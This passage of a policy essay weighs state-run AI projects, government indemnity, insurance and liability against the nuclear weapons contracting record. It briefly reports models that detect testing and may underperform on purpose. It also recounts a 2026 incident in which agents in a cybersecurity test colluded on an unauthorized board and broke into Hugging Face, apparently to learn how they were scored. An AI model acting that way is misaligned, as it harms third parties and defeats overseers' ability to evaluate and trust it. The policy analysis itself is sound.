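None of these proposals settles who would pay for a disaster. Cristian Trout, a researcher who now works for an AI insurance company, makes the most detailed case for involving the state in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). The paper starts from the judgment-proof problem, which is that the damage from some AI disasters could exceed the assets of any developer and its insurers. The government could not credibly refuse to help the victims, so taxpayers already carry part of the risk and charge nothing for it. Trout would make this arrangement explicit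 by requiring anyone developing a model that took more than a set amount of computing to train to buy a government indemnity for each training run, at a price that rose with the danger.

Owners of commercial nuclear plants paid fees for their government indemnity, while weapons contractors paid none. Officials calculated each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power by a fixed rate, so an owner could lower the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more carefully.

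Setting a better price requires an estimate of the risk, and the people who know most about it work for the developers. Trout would survey developers and a larger number of independent experts, and pay them bonuses using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each participant answers a question and predicts how the others will answer, then earns a bonus if their own answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 40 percent say that a planned model has more than a 1 percent chance of causing a certain disaster, but the group predicted only 20 percent would, those who said so earn a bonus. If most participants answer honestly, each does best by answering honestly too. A developer would still gain from understating its own risk, so Trout suggests that officials exclude its answers when setting its fee.

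The plan would need to change for a contractor on cost-plus terms. If the indemnity fee counted as an allowable cost, the government would pay it, and the lab would have no reason to lower it. The contract would have to make the lab pay the fee out of its own profit. Trout also concedes that no government could pay for a disaster that destroyed it, so for the worst risks the fee would work only as a tax on dangerous activity.

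*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) recommends that, for disasters insurers could still cover, the developer alone be liable, without proof of fault, up to a cap, and be required to carry insurance. Trout thinks a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. The benefit he values most is that insurers would act as inspectors. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs engineers who visit power plants and adjust premiums based on what they find. But the company has repeatedly declined to cover existing DOE sites, so the weapons program went without insurer inspections.

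Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two scholars of insurance and cybersecurity, doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI company from a careless one. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) accepts much of this but replies that government officials would struggle too. He argues that insurers could at least charge more for larger operations, which would discourage reckless growth, and refuse to cover companies that lacked basic precautions. He now recommends requiring only the few leading developers to buy insurance, with at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. He would also stop them from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries.

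The insurers he spoke to might cover a few hundred million dollars, for a premium of 6 to 10 percent of that sum. Above about $500 million, he expects the market to fail unless developers insure one another through a jointly owned company or the government forces insurers to pool their money. He also warns that badly designed government backstops create severe moral hazard. He singles out national compensation funds that charge everyone alike, which he considers reasonable only alongside strict regulation. An indemnity that charges contractors nothing would seem to need regulation even more.

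*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) borrows the layers of liability coverage that the Price-Anderson Act sets for commercial nuclear power plants, not the act's terms for weapons sites. Insurers would pay first, then the industry as a whole, and then the government, which could demand security measures, disclosure and premiums in return. The report's many contributors include staff of insurers and of Anthropic and OpenAI.

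Governments help to compensate people whom vaccines injure because vaccination benefits everyone, but Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, doubts that public money should underwrite private AI risk where the public benefit is less clear. A national program would weaken that objection, since the government would be asking for the work, but the objection would apply in full if the same lab sold the same model commercially.

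### How an AI lab differs from a weapons plant

Owning the site would protect the government much less in an AI program than it did at Hanford, where the government owned a reactor that could not be carried away. The key asset of an AI program is the model's weights. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains that anyone with unrestricted access to the weights can easily copy them, though the files may be huge. The contract would therefore have to settle who owned the weights and every copy. There is still a case for a state-owned site. Teams studying the security of existing data centers told Harris and Harris that, on early evidence, the centers could not withstand a determined foreign government. The project would therefore need a new building, which the government could own from the start.

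If the government also owned the weights, it could in principle give them to another company, much as Savannah River passed from DuPont to Westinghouse. It would still need people who understood them. Nearly all of DuPont's staff stayed at the plant because the jobs were there, but AI researchers have other choices. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, predicted in an interview with AI Frontiers that top engineers told to move to rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Merging the labs into one project would also leave no independent company to take over. The DOE had a mild form of this problem when a handful of firms kept winning its contracts in different combinations.

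The greatest difference may be that a delay could also cost an AI lab private sales, since it might sell a version of the same model to the public. A delay at Hanford cost DuPont's chemical business nothing. Suppose that a lab, like the hypothetical plant described earlier, could avert $50 million of expected harm by pausing, but that the pause would also cost it $100 million in private profit. The lab would carry on even if it had to pay for the whole accident. If its customers bought from a rival in the meantime, society would lose much less than $100 million, so the pause could still be worthwhile. Neither a generous fee nor full liability would make the lab pause, so the government would have to separate its government and commercial work, compensate it for the delay or order it to stop.

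The sums are also far larger. The biggest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI, according to Harris and Harris. That is almost a fifth of what Congress appropriates each year outside programs such as Social Security. By July 2026, Trout and colleagues put the industry's spending on AI infrastructure at about $400 billion a year. At Livermore's rate of roughly 3.5 percent, the fee on that amount would be $14 billion a year. The government could hardly fund the whole project as it funded Hanford, so investors would probably stay. With their money in it, the project would have more to lose in a lawsuit, which should make liability more effective, but it would also have more reason to hurry.

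Harm from a weapons plant could spread far, as Hanford's iodine did, but investigators could trace it from a known place. Tran puts nuclear accidents among the less complex risks because the victims are fairly easy to identify and locate, even though the effects last for years. An AI model can cause harm wherever people use it. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian company whose medical chatbot, built on an American model, gives patients bad advice. The company's liability may be fairly clear, but nobody knows what the American developer would owe. A US cap on damages would not bind a foreign court. The bidders for Sellafield had the same worry about American courts and got a separate indemnity for it.

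An indemnity must also define what it covers. The Price-Anderson Act uses a physical test, whether the hazardous properties of nuclear material caused the harm, and courts have disagreed even about that. AI has no equivalent test. Trout suggests covering "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might identify them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the weapon involved or the infrastructure affected. Each criterion would exclude some events. For example, a damage threshold would exclude a near-disaster, much as Three Mile Island did not qualify as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence.

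Insurers prefer risks that are numerous and independent, with losses that have a definite time, place and cause. AI risks are not very independent. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business uses, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once.

Finally, the government needs a way to score the contractor's performance to set an award fee. The DOE struggled to grade safety at Rocky Flats, even though inspectors could count injuries, leaks and unsafe drums. Trout and colleagues tried to work out whether AI incidents were growing faster than AI use, but they did not attempt an absolute accident rate because the counts in the available sources measure very different things. Testing the models directly raises a problem that inspecting a reactor does not. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that some models can tell when they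 are being tested, and could deliberately do badly or hide what they would otherwise do.

### Whether one project would end the race

Supporters of a single project can argue that competition weakens the labs' safety promises. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, lets the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer gets ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a government project could apply the same danger thresholds to everyone, without fear that the least careful company would win. Combining the labs might also lengthen the American lead over China, which would give the program more time to stop and check its work.

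Barnett and Scher (2025) acknowledge these advantages in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* but still oppose the idea. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. They compare a US national project with continued private development under light regulation.

| Risk | National project | Light regulation |
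|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | High | High |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Low | High |
| War | High | Mid |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad values | High | Mid |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, but they show clearly where the disagreement lies. A single project could guard its models better and keep them from terrorists, but the race with China would continue and might get worse. Barnett and Scher would prefer that governments build the means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere.

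The proposals give some support to the fear that a state project would hurry. The commission included racing in its recommendation. Harris and Harris want the project to study whether it can control its models, but to balance that against "an imperative for speed". They also want American agencies to disrupt Chinese AI projects from the outset. They want better intelligence on China partly so that the United States could decide not to build superintelligence if it seemed uncontrollable. That option would be very valuable, but it might be hard to use in a program built to win.

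A national program might not end domestic competition. Researchers who disliked its restrictions could leave for private companies, and unless the government stopped those companies from training similar models, it would be just one more competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to take control of the necessary computing power, but lawyers dispute whether the law allows this.

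Hanford had no American competitor in 1944, but it still dissolved fuel early because the government wanted plutonium quickly. Its emissions fell once the AEC asked for cleaner air. In the weapons programs, the government was usually the party pushing for speed. A single AI project would make it much easier for the government to slow down once it had decided to, but it wouldn't make the government any more willing to do so.

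A national project would also be more secretive, partly for good reason: if a rival can steal each advance, working faster only speeds up the rival. But Sella Nevo, who led a study of how to protect model weights, told AI Frontiers that most of a lab's work does not require direct access to the full weights of its most advanced model, so only small groups would have to work in isolation. A government could similarly keep weights and methods secret while publishing what went wrong and whom it affected. The weapons program often kept all of this secret, and people downwind of Hanford waited some forty years to learn what radioactive material they had breathed.

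### The Hugging Face break-in under a different contract

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers. California sued OpenAI on November 16, and OpenAI may still win.

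Suppose instead that OpenAI had run the test at a government-owned site under a management and operating contract, with the kind of indemnity weapons contractors have.

The government would then have compensated Hugging Face and any other victims and paid OpenAI's legal bills. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI now has to bear both costs itself. The indemnity might not have covered penalties, since the Price-Anderson Act did not cover Rockwell's fines for mishandling waste. If California had won a penalty instead of compensation, OpenAI might have had to pay it, unless the contract treated it as an allowable cost. The indemnity would have helped the victims less than the one at Fernald did, because OpenAI is far better able to pay a claim than National Lead of Ohio was.

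Under the contractor model, OpenAI would have had an award fee to lose, which its known federal contracts do not include. After the drum from Los Alamos burst, the laboratory's operator lost $57 million. A similar cut would have been embarrassing for OpenAI, but small beside the billions that Anthropic says its dispute with the Pentagon cost it. The officials grading OpenAI would also have wanted the results of the test. Like the officials at Los Alamos, they might well have rated the technical work highly while marking down the operations.

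METR published its findings within weeks, although it has no legal power to demand records. A government owner would have that power, but it would also be investigating a test it had commissioned, and it could classify the result. When the P reactor at Savannah River behaved strangely in 1988, the DOE's local office approved a restart without checking DuPont's explanation. The department's inspector general and GAO could have examined the break-in later, but Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that such offices have the technical knowledge to judge how an AI project manages its risks. She would create a special inspector general to do this.

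The right to sue would have become less certain. Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI, but OpenAI might have argued that it was following the government's specifications. The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, rejected that defense in the Hanford litigation largely because Congress had promised in the Price-Anderson Act to pay victims. No such law exists for AI, and companies with an indemnity under Public Law 85-804 keep their usual defenses. If the defense succeeded, OpenAI would owe nothing, so the government would have nothing to indemnify. If Hugging Face then sued the government, the government could claim its own immunity for policy decisions. California might first have had to establish that it had any authority over the site, which the DOE denied to New Mexico after the Los Alamos drum burst.

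The case also shows that an incident is hard to define. If an indemnity covers a fixed sum for each incident, someone has to decide whether 700 agents caused one incident or 700. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to state in advance when separate losses would count as one.

Under these assumptions, the government would have gained better access to the evidence, while the public would probably have learned less and learned it later. OpenAI would have faced less legal risk. Most of these effects come from particular contract terms, so different terms could change them.

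### Terms that both sides could test

Four terms from the nuclear record and the AI proposals could be tested on a small program. Defenders and critics of the contractor model could agree before the trial on what would change their minds.

| Term | Result that would favor the model | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A fee that depends heavily on safety | Two separate panels give a lab similar scores, and low scores reduce its fee | The panels disagree widely, or officials raise the scores |
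| A share of losses that the lab pays itself | The lab reports near misses promptly, and inspectors find few that it left out | Reports fall while inspectors find more |
| Recovery of damages for gross negligence | Capable labs still bid and ask for little extra | Capable labs refuse, or demand far higher fees |
| An outside inspector who can stop work | Work stops when the inspector orders it, even if officials object | Officials overrule the inspector or learn to avoid asking |

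The safety-weighted fee is the weakest of the four on past evidence, because a local manager at Rocky Flats could raise EG&G's total. An AI contract could forbid such changes and assign the scoring to people who do not need the product. It should also let the lab keep its fee during a pause.

The retained share has to be large enough to change the contractor's decisions. In the earlier example, a contractor that bore six percent of the $5 billion loss would have chosen to pause. Insurers use deductibles for the same purpose. The contract must also forbid the lab from charging its share back to the government. But a lab that pays for accidents also has a reason to conceal them. Trout and colleagues warn that companies facing lawsuits may bury the findings of their own investigations. A fall in reported incidents would therefore be weak evidence of better safety unless someone outside the lab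 was also looking for incidents.

Nuclear contractors warned Congress that recovery for gross negligence would drive good firms away. The government could test that claim by asking each lab for two bids, one with protection from such recovery and one without. The difference in price would show how much the protection was worth to them. Bidders have an incentive to exaggerate the difference, but a weaker one if several are competing.

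The inspector could start with a smaller institution. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a contractor-run laboratory, sponsored by the Commerce Department, that would test other people's models without having to build frontier models itself. It could pay more than the civil service, where the usual salary cap is about half of what AI companies often pay new PhDs. An existing software laboratory of comparable size has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. Recent laboratories of this type took about 18 months to set up, which is a long time in AI. The Federation of American Scientists also reports complaints that the DOE micromanages its own laboratories, and this one's supervisors could do the same.

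Such a laboratory would give the government people who could tell when a lab's explanation was wrong, which the DOE's office at Savannah River lacked. Harris and Harris add that officials need to hear directly from a lab's researchers, because some labs carefully filter what they tell the government. Congress would have to grant the power to stop work and make it binding on both the lab and the agency that owned the project. Regular drills could show whether that power bound them. The inspector would order a halt without warning, and Congress would learn how long the work took to stop and who had tried to prevent it.
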